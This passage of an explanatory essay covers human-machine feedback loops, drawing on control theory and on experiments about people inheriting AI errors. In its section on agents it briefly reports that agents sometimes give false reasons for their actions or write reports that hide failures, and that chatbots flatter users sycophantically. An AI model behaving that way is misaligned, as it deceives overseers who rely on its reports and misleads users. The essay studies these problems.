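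Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, would count this dependence on the starting point as unfair. In their model of lending, a system issues decisions, each borrower replies with a probability that depends on the decision and on private circumstances, and the lender later retrains the system on filtered records of what borrowers did. Their standard of "equal impact" requires every borrower's average outcome to settle at the same value in the long run, whatever the initial conditions. Random replies can meet this standard because it concerns averages, but feedback can prevent it from being met. They cite a proof that a controller which responds to its accumulated past errors may make long-run averages depend on the starting point, even in cases that look harmless. The software toolkit *humancompatible.interconnect* (2025) extends the model to AI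 systems that feed into one another.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why classical control theory is of limited help here. The theory generally assumes that the controller's commands do not change the mathematical description of the controlled system. A lender that starts telling applicants how to improve their scores creates a feedback loop that did not exist when it collected its data, so its model of how applicants behave may no longer be valid.

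### A machine with known odds

A casino owner cannot control where a roulette ball lands, but he can predict his yearly takings quite well because he knows the odds and sets the payouts. He controls the takings by Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which requires someone to set an attainable goal and reach it reliably.

People can steer a fixed probabilistic model in the same way. Suppose a model's recommendations on salaried applicants are right 80 per cent of the time, and each run on a file is an independent draw. If the bank runs the model five times and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If the model is right on only 30 per cent of runs for self-employed applicants, five runs would lower the success rate to about 16 per cent, so the bank should send those files straight to an officer. The bank can make these choices without removing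 the randomness, as long as it knows the odds for each kind of file.

Randomness can help a bank detect that an officer has lost her independence. Suppose the model recommends approving 800 of 1,000 similar files and rejecting the other 200, and only chance determines which. If the officer approves 75 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, the recommendation probably accounts for most of the difference, since the files do not differ systematically. The bank cannot make this comparison with a deterministic model, whose recommendations differ only when the files do.

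The difficulty that Tsamados and colleagues describe therefore comes largely from *unknown* odds. They observe that a foundation model can produce an almost boundless range of outputs, but a deterministic program with as many possible inputs could surprise an operator just as often. They suggest that developers can form approximate expectations by measuring how sensitive a system is to its data and re-evaluating it whenever new data come in. This advice works best when the data do not depend on the system's own earlier outputs.

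### The separation principle

Control theory has a theorem called the *separation principle*, which sounds like an answer to this dispute. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) describes it as the result that, in certain cases, engineers can solve the problem of estimating a system's state separately from the problem of controlling it. In the standard case, the system is linear, so the effects of different inputs add up. The cost is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the errors and of the effort used to correct them. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that random disturbances follow a bell curve.

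Under these conditions, the best controller estimates the state and then acts as if the estimate were exactly right. Engineers call the second step *certainty equivalence*.

Suppose a tank should hold water at a set level. Let *x* be the number of centimetres by which the water is too high, and *u* the change in level that a pump produces. The cost is the square of the remaining error plus the square of the amount pumped, (*x* + *u*)² + *u*². Past records suggest that *x* is about 6, with a variance of 4. A gauge whose errors also have a variance of 4 reads 10. Because the two sources are equally reliable, the best estimate is 8, with a variance of 2. The expected cost is

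(8 + *u*)² + 2 + *u*².

The pump should lower the water by 4 centimetres, which gives an expected cost of 34. Lowering it by 3 or 5 would raise the expected cost to 36. The variance adds 2 to the cost whatever the pump does, so 4 centimetres would still be the best choice with a less accurate gauge that led to the same estimate. Pumping adds no uncertainty about the level, because the controller can adjust its estimate by the exact amount pumped. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states more generally that the cost remaining under the best control comes from estimation uncertainty that no control policy could reduce.

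This example contains both noise and feedback. The reading determines how much the pump moves, and the pumping changes the next reading. Proving that estimation and control still separate in such a loop was harder than many engineers expected. Georgiou and Lindquist trace the difficulty to the "circular dependence between control and observations". Some early authors assumed that the choice of control could not affect the accuracy of the estimate. The problem does not arise when a controller works in discrete steps, because each action can depend only on earlier readings. In continuous time, separation needs its own proof.

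The theorem separates two jobs that the controller does, estimating and acting. The controller and the tank remain joined in a loop, and the theorem applies in the same way whether the controller is a person or a computer. Whether the theorem holds or fails is therefore not evidence of whether a loan officer judges independently of a model or has merged with it.

### When an action changes what there is to learn

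The separation principle can fail when an action affects how much the controller learns. Alexander Feldbaum introduced the idea of *dual control* in 1960. He observed that the controller of an uncertain process has to steer it towards a goal and also probe it, disturbing it a little to learn how it works, as Corva (2026) recounts in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*.

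Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, reduce this to one equation, which suits a bank well. Let *u* be the amount that a bank lends to a new kind of borrower, *b* the unknown profit on each unit lent, and *y* the total profit that the bank sees:

*y* = *bu* + noise.

If *b* and the noise both start with a variance of 1, the variance of *b* after one round of lending is 1/(1 + *u*²). If the bank doesn't lend, it learns nothing about *b* and the variance stays at 1. Lending 2 units cuts the variance to 0.2.

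Suppose the bank expects to lose 0.5 on each unit it lends to a group of borrowers. If it treats this estimate as true, it will reject them all and never learn whether the estimate was wrong. A trial of 2 units would cost the bank 1 on average, but it might show that the borrowers are profitable, and the bank could then lend them more. This chance is worth, on average, about 0.16 for each unit the bank could later lend in a single round, so the trial is worth its cost if the bank could later lend more than about six units. If it could lend only four, no trial of any size would pay, and the bank should act on its first estimate.

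In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a controller does best to act on its estimate and ignore the value of probing if, and only if, its actions have no effect on the accuracy of later estimates. The "if" part stands, but according to Wang and colleagues, Derpich and Yüksel later found a subtle error in the argument for "only if" and gave a counterexample. Wang and colleagues add that, at a single step of the calculation, acting on the estimate can remain best even when the action changes the uncertainty, if it leaves the expected future cost unchanged. A design that separates estimation from control is therefore suspect when control affects learning, but not necessarily wrong.

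An action can also change how noisy the controller's sensor readings are. Corva, an independent researcher, gives an example in which the variance of the sensor's noise is 1 + *x*², so readings get worse as the system's state *x* moves away from zero. The variance of the estimate is 2 before the reading. A reading taken at 0 lowers it to about 0.67, while a reading taken at 2 lowers it only to about 1.43. Corva compares staying at 0 to walking closer to read a sign. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) describes the controller's task in such cases as trading immediate cost against information.

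Engineers who ignore this effect can get poor results. In an example from *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026), one input carries a penalty and does not move the system. A controller built on the separation principle never uses that input because it ignores how inputs affect what it observes. As a result, it does little better than a plan fixed in advance. The same method is optimal in other cases.

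The lesson applies directly to a bank learning about borrowers. It also applies to an officer learning about the model, since she will find out little about where it fails if she uses it only on easy files. In the other direction, it applies to a machine that treats human input as evidence, as in an assistance game, because such a machine may gain by asking a question whose answer it does not need immediately.

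The analogy weakens when the unknown quantity is a person's judgement. In the equation, *b* stays the same however much the bank lends, but a loan officer who answers a hundred questions about acceptable risk may change their mind about what is acceptable. Dual control explains why a controller may need to disturb a system to learn about it, but the standard example leaves out any lasting change that the disturbance causes in the quantity the controller is trying to measure.

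### Two controllers with different information

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen constructed a problem in which simple rules fail for another reason. Two controllers share a goal but have different information. The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian.

One version starts with a random number *x* that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Controller A sees the number exactly and can change it by any amount *a*, which adds a penalty of 0.04 × *a*². Controller B sees the result only through noise with a standard deviation of 1, and can then subtract any amount without penalty. The pair's total penalty also includes the square of whatever remains.

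If A does nothing, B's errors incur an average penalty of about 0.96. If A cancels the whole number, the average penalty is 1. The best rule in which each controller responds in proportion to what it sees also averages about 0.96. A can do better by moving every positive number to exactly +5 and every negative number to −5. These moves incur an average penalty of about 0.40, and B can then almost always tell which of the two numbers it is seeing and subtract it, so A's action also serves as a message to B. More elaborate rules reduce the penalty further, but nobody has yet found the best one.

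Corva stresses that this failure has a different cause from the one in dual control. This failure arises because the controllers act on different information and cannot share what they know, whereas dual control causes trouble even for a single controller that remembers everything.

Like Witsenhausen's controllers, the loan officer and the model each have information the other lacks. If the bank logs only "approve" or "reject", her decision is also her only message to the next model. The best way for her to decide and the best way to train on her decisions then depend on each other, so a bank that designed the two separately could do worse than one that designed them together, even if both stayed fixed.

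But the bank can let the officer record her reasons and let the model display more of the evidence behind a recommendation, a remedy that Witsenhausen ruled out. His problem also assumes that one designer chooses both rules in advance, which nobody can do for a loan officer. Neither of his controllers learns from the other or changes the other's judgement. The counterexample therefore concerns the limits of separate design and has little bearing on whether a person can judge independently.

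### How much a test can prove

Randomness changes what a test can prove, because a single success is weak evidence of how often a random program fails. A success has a probability of 0.99 if the program fails on 1 per cent of attempts and 0.90 if it fails on 10 per cent, so one success favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.1.

A run of successes gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual limit is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

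(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and about 300 to claim that it fails less than once in 100. If one of *n* trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

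The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases that the system will meet in use. Ten runs on each of 30 files are not equivalent to 300 independent files. The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same, and feedback undermines this assumption more than randomness does. If a bank checks 3,000 recommendations and finds no serious error, the limit for that version of the model is 0.1 per cent. After the bank retrains the model, the old record counts only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one, and the bank may have to start counting again from zero.

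If the bank measures how often the officer and the model together approve a bad loan, the result describes the officer as she was during the test. A tester can overcome randomness by collecting more cases, but extra cases from last year do not help much if the officer and the model have both changed since.

### A language model without random sampling

Most language models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random their choice of words is. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next word. If randomness were what joined the model to its user, a temperature of 0 should separate them.

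Removing the random draw makes the model's output a fixed function of its parameters and the conversation so far, but it doesn't remove feedback. The user writes half of that conversation, responding to what the model has already produced. Two people who open with the same question and react differently to the first answer may get quite different advice ten messages later. If the developer trains the next version on their replies, the parameters will change too.

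*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gives some evidence of how much the conversation matters. The study tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with another language model playing the user. Models scored on average 39 per cent lower when they received a task in pieces over several turns than when they received it in one complete message. When they received the same pieces in a single message, they kept about 95 per cent of their performance, so the drop came mainly from the exchange of messages and not from the wording of the pieces.

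The researchers also measured unreliability, which they defined as the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores (out of 100) over repeated runs of the same task. They then lowered the temperature of two OpenAI models.

| Model and form of the task | Unreliability at temperature 1 | Unreliability at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one message | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, in pieces | 41.0 | 31.8 |
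| GPT-4o-mini, one message | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, in pieces | 49.8 | 51.0 |

In this table's conversations, the simulated user kept a temperature of 1. When the researchers set both the user's and the model's temperature to 0, unreliability was still around 30 points, probably because a small difference in an early answer changes the user's next message, which changes the following answer, and so on. They also found that models relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts, including wrong ones, so a bad start tended to persist.

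This experiment does not isolate feedback perfectly, because language models are not fully repeatable in practice even at a temperature of 0, and the conversation could amplify the remaining randomness. The simulated users were programs, and real people might notice a misunderstanding and correct it, or give up. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle long exchanges better. But however reliable models become, their output will still depend on what the user writes if they take the conversation as input.

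### Designing for a person inside the loop

Engineers who accept that people and machines are coupled can still try to guarantee safety, for example by including the person in the mathematical model of the system.

Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta (2025), in *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers*, object to the usual way of certifying that a controller is safe, which treats human input as a random disturbance from outside. People often act in response to what a machine has just done. For example, a woman with type 1 diabetes who uses an automatic insulin pump might see her blood sugar falling after a dose and eat something sweet. Her blood sugar then rises, and the pump delivers more insulin. A designer who treated this feedback as randomness would assume that she was no more likely to snack after a large dose than at any other time, and the safety certificate could be wrong as a result.

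Banerjee and colleagues instead model the person's mind, her body and the controller as one system. Her mind is in the loop because she changes the settings and responds to the readings. Her body is part of the *plant*, the engineers' word for what a controller regulates. The model of her mind combines a random process for spontaneous events with rules for how she responds to events. Their main theorem is that the controller meets its safety requirements with probability at least *p* if her actions stay within a region that the model defines. They demonstrate the method on insulin delivery and on automatic braking in cars.

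The guarantee therefore includes both randomness and feedback. Its weak point is the model of the person. McRuer and Krendel's pilots changed how they flew to suit each aircraft, and a patient may also change her eating habits once she trusts the pump. If her new habits take her outside the region, the guarantee no longer applies.

In *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, Inoue and Gupta (2018) describe a controller that gives a person a range of permitted actions. She can pick any of them for any reason, so the controller doesn't have to predict her choice. They prove that the whole system remains stable whichever she picks, provided that the plant and the controller are each stable and the controller contains an accurate model of the plant.

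A one-variable case shows why this works. Suppose the output is *y* = *u* + *w*, where *u* is the person's action and *w* is an outside disturbance, and the target is 0. If *w* is 10, the ideal action is −10, and the controller might allow anything from −11 to −9. The person chooses −9, so the output is 1. The controller has access to her action, so it can subtract it from the output and calculate that the disturbance is still 10. It therefore offers the same range again, which means her choice affects the output but not what the controller offers next.

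The method thus keeps her decisions from feeding back into the controller. If the controller's model of the plant were wrong, the subtraction would leave a remainder that depended on her choice, and her decisions would partly feed back again. Her freedom to choose also reduces accuracy somewhat, though the designer can limit the loss by narrowing the range of choices. In a numerical test, a disturbance that would have moved the output by 3.5 moved it by at most 0.2 in the long run, and the simulated decision-makers met their own aims better than they did with no choice.

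Inoue and Gupta then deliberately restore some feedback by letting the controller learn from people's choices and reshape the range to suit their preferences, but only in ways that keep the error within the same guaranteed limit. This lowers the simulated decision-makers' costs further. A learning machine can therefore respond to its users and still keep at least one guarantee, if its designers prevent the learning from changing some part of its behaviour.

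Their theorem requires a stable plant that the controller can model accurately, and a language model or a loan officer hardly fits that description. A bank could still apply the principle by setting limits that neither the officer nor the retraining can change. If it allows her 100 loans a quarter of at most £50,000 each, all 100 could be bad, but the bank cannot lose more than £5 million of what she lends that quarter, however much the model has influenced her decisions.

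## Whether the human's judgement stays independent of the machine

Limits on loan size protect a bank from a loan officer who has stopped judging for herself, but the bank employs her to catch the model's mistakes. The number she catches depends on how often she makes mistakes herself and whether she makes them on the same files as the model.

### When both miss the same error

Suppose the model gives a wrong recommendation on 5 per cent of files and the officer decides wrongly on 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent, of files. If not, the result also depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors:

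P(both wrong) = *pq* + ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is the model's error rate and *q* is the officer's. With a correlation of 0.3, the second term adds about 2.6 percentage points, so both fail on about 3.6 per cent of files. In 1,000 files, of which the model gets 50 wrong, the correlation has these effects:

| Correlation | Files both get wrong | Model errors the officer catches | Officer's own errors in total |
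|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 14 | 200 |
| 0.46 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 0 | 200 |

The officer makes 200 mistakes in every row, so a bank that looks only at her overall accuracy cannot tell whether she catches 40 of the model's errors or none.

In this example, a large loss of skill does less damage than a moderate correlation between her errors and the model's. If her error rate rose from 20 to 30 per cent but her errors stayed independent of the model's, both would be wrong on only 1.5 per cent of files.

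A correlation does not prove that the model has influenced her, because some files mislead everyone. A forged payslip, for example, may deceive an officer and a model that have never had any contact. To isolate the model's influence, researchers have to compare people who see its answers with similar people who do not, preferably assigning them to the two groups at random.

### Judging before or after the machine

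In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to estimate how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. A program supplied risk scores, some of them wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in this experiment were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the score and then answered again. They were less accurate if they saw the score first or not at all. In a related experiment, Green and Chen found that people followed the program more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. A person and a program can therefore make the same errors because they share a prejudice, and the program's agreement then strengthens the person's prejudice.

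Agudo and colleagues tested 150 people in Spain to see whether it matters if people make a judgement before or after seeing an AI system's answer. Each participant read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The AI system, which was fictitious, gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong answer in the third. In the third case, 66 per cent of the people who judged before seeing the system's answer were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged afterwards.

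Most of this advantage then disappeared. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong answer and could confirm or change it, only 43 per cent finished with the right verdict, compared with 34 per cent of the other group at the same step. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the machine's answer outright, but another 67 settled on "medium". Some of those 67 might have chosen it anyway, but counting only full agreement with the machine would miss much of its effect.

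A second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases with clearer evidence. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the machine indicated guilt, people who had not yet seen its answer rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, and people who had seen it gave 28. When the evidence pointed to guilt but the machine indicated innocence, the ratings were 80 without its answer and 71 with it. Both differences are medium-sized, at about half a standard deviation. After both groups had seen the machine's answers, about 30 per cent of each group chose correctly in all three cases where it was wrong.

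A loan officer's first decision is therefore better evidence of her independent judgement than her final one. If the bank lets her revise the first decision and keeps only the revision, it may lose most of what it gained by asking her early. Judging first can also make people less accurate. In the first experiment, 63 per cent of the people who had seen the machine's correct answers were right in both of the easier cases, compared with 35 per cent of those who had not. The second experiment showed no significant difference of this kind.

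Outside the laboratory, researchers often have only a record of how frequently people overrule a program. Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, and they disagree with it about 3 per cent of the time. Yet only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues treat such rare disagreement as a sign of excessive compliance, and it may be one. But careful officials would also agree with the program most of the time if it classed most prisoners as low risk and was usually right about them.

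*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes the same ambiguity in hospitals where clinicians review AI-written drafts. A clinician who changes very little may have received a good draft or read the draft carelessly. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that the clinician checked well either. In a study of generative AI that extracted measures of hospital quality from records, human error accounted for nearly half of the differences between the AI and the human reviewers.

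### Errors that outlast the machine

An officer who follows a bad recommendation might still judge well later without one. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a made-up medical task. Participants classed images of tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A supposed AI system labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones.

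In an experiment with 199 people, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified 35 per cent of these samples, while those who worked alone misclassified 6 per cent. After the researchers switched the AI off, the error rate of those who had used it fell to 18 per cent, still more than three times the 5 per cent of those who had never used it.

Another 197 people did the task both with and without the AI. Those who started with the AI made errors on 37 per cent of the critical samples, and then on 33 per cent without it. Those who started alone made errors on 7 per cent, then on 37 per cent once they had the AI, so practising alone first did not protect them. The bias also affected how people classed new samples in which neither colour was in the majority. People who had already used the AI classed an average of 3.7 out of five of these in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people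 who had not yet used it. About 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

These experiments measured effects over minutes, and the participants had no professional knowledge to rely on. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. In the first of the three experiments, which used 169 students, those with the AI made an average of 2.2 errors on ten critical samples, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so some people followed the bad advice most of the time while many others rarely did.

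Some evidence comes from professionals. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental-health emergencies, while people who received no recommendations showed no bias. In later work, they discuss a case study by Kwong and colleagues of clinicians whose decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. The case resembles Baum and Laux's example of an intensive-care clinician, which they offered as an illustration without data, but a single case study cannot show how common such changes are.

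*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied whether people's judgements drift towards a machine's even when they always answer before it does. Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw a neural network's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the network answered "more sad" about 65 per cent of the time.

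Before they used the network, 50 participants answered "more sad" about half the time. By the last of six blocks of trials, their *first* answers were "more sad" 61 per cent of the time. Recording her decision before she sees a recommendation therefore protects a loan officer from that recommendation (*y*), but not from the hundreds she has already read (the history *h*).

People who saw other people's answers did not drift in this way. Those answers were less biased than the network's, so Glickman and Sharot also switched the labels. They told one group that the network's answers came from a person and another group that a person's answers came from an AI. Both groups drifted to about 55 per cent. The label strongly affected whether people changed their answer after a disagreement. They changed it 33 per cent of the time when they disagreed with the network, 11 per cent when they disagreed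 with another person, and 32 per cent when they disagreed with a person they believed was an AI.

A machine's influence can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, and worked with an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm in turn. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they still answered before the algorithm did. The biased algorithm overestimated by about 25 points and raised their answers by about 2 points. In follow-up studies of 50 people each, with longer exposure, the accurate algorithm reduced the error by 3.6 points and the biased one raised answers by 5.

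The researchers measured equal influence from the accurate and biased algorithms, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more. A bank therefore cannot rely on its officers to report how much a model has influenced them.

An officer can become worse at checking the model while becoming better at judging loans. If learning from the model's recommendations cuts her error rate from 20 to 10 per cent, but her errors develop a correlation of 0.3 with the model's, the share of files that both get wrong rises from 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The bank would see her accuracy improve, but it would let through more of the model's mistakes.

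### Whether a warning restores independence

The simplest way to protect people's judgement would be to warn them that the machine makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such a warning in three experiments with the tissue task.

In the first experiment, they told some of 175 students that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80 per cent were correct, and gave the rest no figure. With the AI on, the students told about errors misclassified 13 per cent of the critical samples, those told the success rate 20 per cent, and those given no figure 29 per cent. The only significant difference was between the first and last groups, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase. The pattern suggests that people are more careful when they hear about errors than when they hear the same fact as a success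 rate, but the experiment did not establish that one wording was better than the other.

The students who received no figure gave the most accurate estimate of how often the AI was wrong, 22 per cent against a true rate of about 17, but they still made the most errors. Knowing how often a machine fails is of limited use to a person who cannot tell where it fails. For example, a loan officer who knows that a model is wrong on one file in 20 may not know which one to reject.

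In the second experiment, 198 people worked with the AI, and half of them first read a general one-sentence warning that such systems can be biased and make mistakes. While the AI was on, the warned group misclassified about 17 per cent of the critical samples, against about 30 per cent in the other group. After the AI was turned off, the figures were about 14 and 28 per cent.

The third experiment repeated the test with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never received any recommendations. The results were less encouraging:

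| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Warned, used the AI | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned, used the AI | 35% | 24% |
| Warned, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still reduced the bias that remained once the AI was off, because in that final phase the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so it is unclear whether the warning caused the gap between 15 and 24 per cent.

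All three experiments were simpler than most real work. The machine was always wrong about one kind of sample, and anyone who followed it could have caught the error by looking at the cells shown on the screen beside the machine's label.

### Language models and agents

A person who oversees an AI agent often has less evidence to check. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent can produce long plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than its user can review them. Some of this material may mislead, because agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions or write reports that hide a failure. Overseers who rely on such a report can share the agent's error even if they are alert, sceptical and highly skilled. In Rahwan's credit-scoring example, the reviewer would probably have missed the mistyped age if an agent had supplied a summary without the photograph.

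Experienced programmers appear to use shortcuts that make this problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed the automated tests. Tests are independent evidence only if they cover the kind of mistake the agent has made. Other studies they cite found that people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that a chatbot's answer was accurate, although a language model can produce both when the answer is wrong.

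Another difficulty is that users who receive many permission requests from agents stop paying close attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue. In the terms of the off-switch game, the user's approval rate for bad actions rises towards 1, so her approval gradually stops being evidence that an action is good.

Chatbots can also lose their independence from the *user* by being sycophantic, which means they tend to agree with the user or flatter them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026), which found that sycophantic answers were common among the leading models. Such answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but more trusting of the model and more dependent on it.

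Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should judge first, an AI should then give a second opinion, and a third party should examine any disagreement. This works if the person's opinion does not influence the AI's. If a loan officer tells a sycophantic model that she is inclined to approve an applicant, and it agrees, both approvals rest on her judgement alone. She would do better to give the model the file without her opinion.

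Mitchell and colleagues go further, concluding from this research that overseeing AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They cite early evidence of weaker critical thinking among people who use these systems for long periods. They also cite an analysis of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, which found that some users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality and that users rated those conversations favourably.

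This position paper takes some of its evidence about agents from programmers' self-reports. Findings that people use shortcuts or feel less engaged show how an independent check might fail, but not how many of an agent's errors a person misses that she would have caught if she had done the work herself. Vicente and Matute's experiments make this comparison for a task with coloured cells. A similar comparison for agents would make the case against human oversight of them much stronger.

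### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Bainbridge predicted that operators lose skills they no longer use, which affects what they can do once the machine is gone. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their *adenoma detection rate*, the proportion of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Some doctors now use a program that marks possible growths on the video.

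*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The researchers compared examinations done without the program in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This is roughly one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

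The study has the advantage of measuring something that matters to patients in ordinary practice. But it did not randomly assign doctors to use the program, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have fallen for an unrelated reason. The review found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss and treats the result as an early signal.

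The study also measures something different from the experiments on inherited errors. Doctors who find fewer adenomas after using a program have a higher error rate, *q*, but they may not miss the *same* adenomas as the program. To find out, researchers would have to run the program on recordings of the unassisted examinations and see whether it misses the newly missed growths too. If it marks them, the doctors and the program could still work well together while the program is on, but the hospital would depend on it more than before.

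People who learn with the program from the start may fare differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with such a program with doctors who had trained conventionally. The first group performed better in their later colonoscopies. This resembles the finding that people became better at judging dots after working with an accurate algorithm. However, the study covered only six doctors, so individual differences between them could easily have contributed to the result.

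### When people resist errors or the pair does better

Independent errors help only if someone combines the two judgements well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) that Wilson and colleagues cite, examined when a human and an AI together do better than the better of them alone. Its main result was that on average they do worse, which can happen even when people judge quite independently. For example, an officer who overrules a more accurate model at random makes errors of her own, and the final decisions are worse than if she had followed the model.

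*Putting a human in the loop* tested whether people catch a program's worst errors, which would make them useful as an emergency brake even if their small corrections did no good. Participants could adjust the program's predictions of someone's performance, expressed as a percentile. They changed most of the predictions, but they adjusted only 60 per cent of the worst ones, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, compared with 64 per cent of the better ones. They also made smaller adjustments to the worst predictions, averaging 9.6 points against 11.3.

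People seem to hold on to their judgement more easily when they have already formed one, have strong evidence of their own, and know that the machine is fallible, although none of these conditions completely protected people in the studies. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers had told them that the program was right only 68 per cent of the time, and participants rarely changed their predictions. In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, the witness statements clearly contradicted the machine's wrong verdict, and few people fully accepted it.

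In colonoscopy, doctors assisted by a program have done better than doctors working alone. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors using the program found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of patients and doctors without it in 46.6 per cent. The improvement was significant among doctors who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, but not among the others. The trial did not need to compare assisted doctors with the program alone, because the program cannot examine a patient by itself.

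This is probably partly because of how the program helps. It marks a place on the screen, and an experienced doctor can look there and decide whether the mark is a false alarm. She doesn't need to be independent of the program to benefit from it, as long as she keeps searching the areas it has not marked. There is some doubt about the size of the benefit, however. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials found higher detection rates, but more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned the effect.

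Learning how a decision turned out may also help people decide when to trust a machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the survey by Vaccaro and colleagues, most of which gave participants little opportunity to learn. Pairs tended to do better in studies that told people the outcomes of their decisions. When the AI also explained its recommendations, pairs tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone if people were told the outcomes, but not otherwise. People who never learn who was right may accept an explanation because it is persuasive.

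The paper calls this evidence tentative, because the studies differed in many other ways and only an experiment that varies the feedback could show that it causes the improvement. If feedback does cause it, the loan officer is at a disadvantage, because repayments take years to come in and the clearest feedback she gets every day is whether the model agrees with her.

### What this means for the dispute

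The experiments are evidence against the assumption that a person stays independent of the machine by default. They are weaker evidence against the version of the outside-controller view that says an organisation has to build that independence, because people judged better when the machine was wrong if they had not yet seen its answer. But Glickman and Sharot's results limit this defence, since repeated exposure to the machine changed even the judgements people made before seeing its answer.

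These experiments are good evidence for the one-system view's claim about method. On Vicente and Matute's critical samples, people made errors about 5 per cent of the time alone and around 35 per cent with the AI, so testing them alone would not have predicted how they performed with it. The experiments give much less support to the claim that human and machine control each other equally. Most participants' answers still followed the evidence most of the time, and in nearly all of the experiments the machine did not respond to the participants at all.

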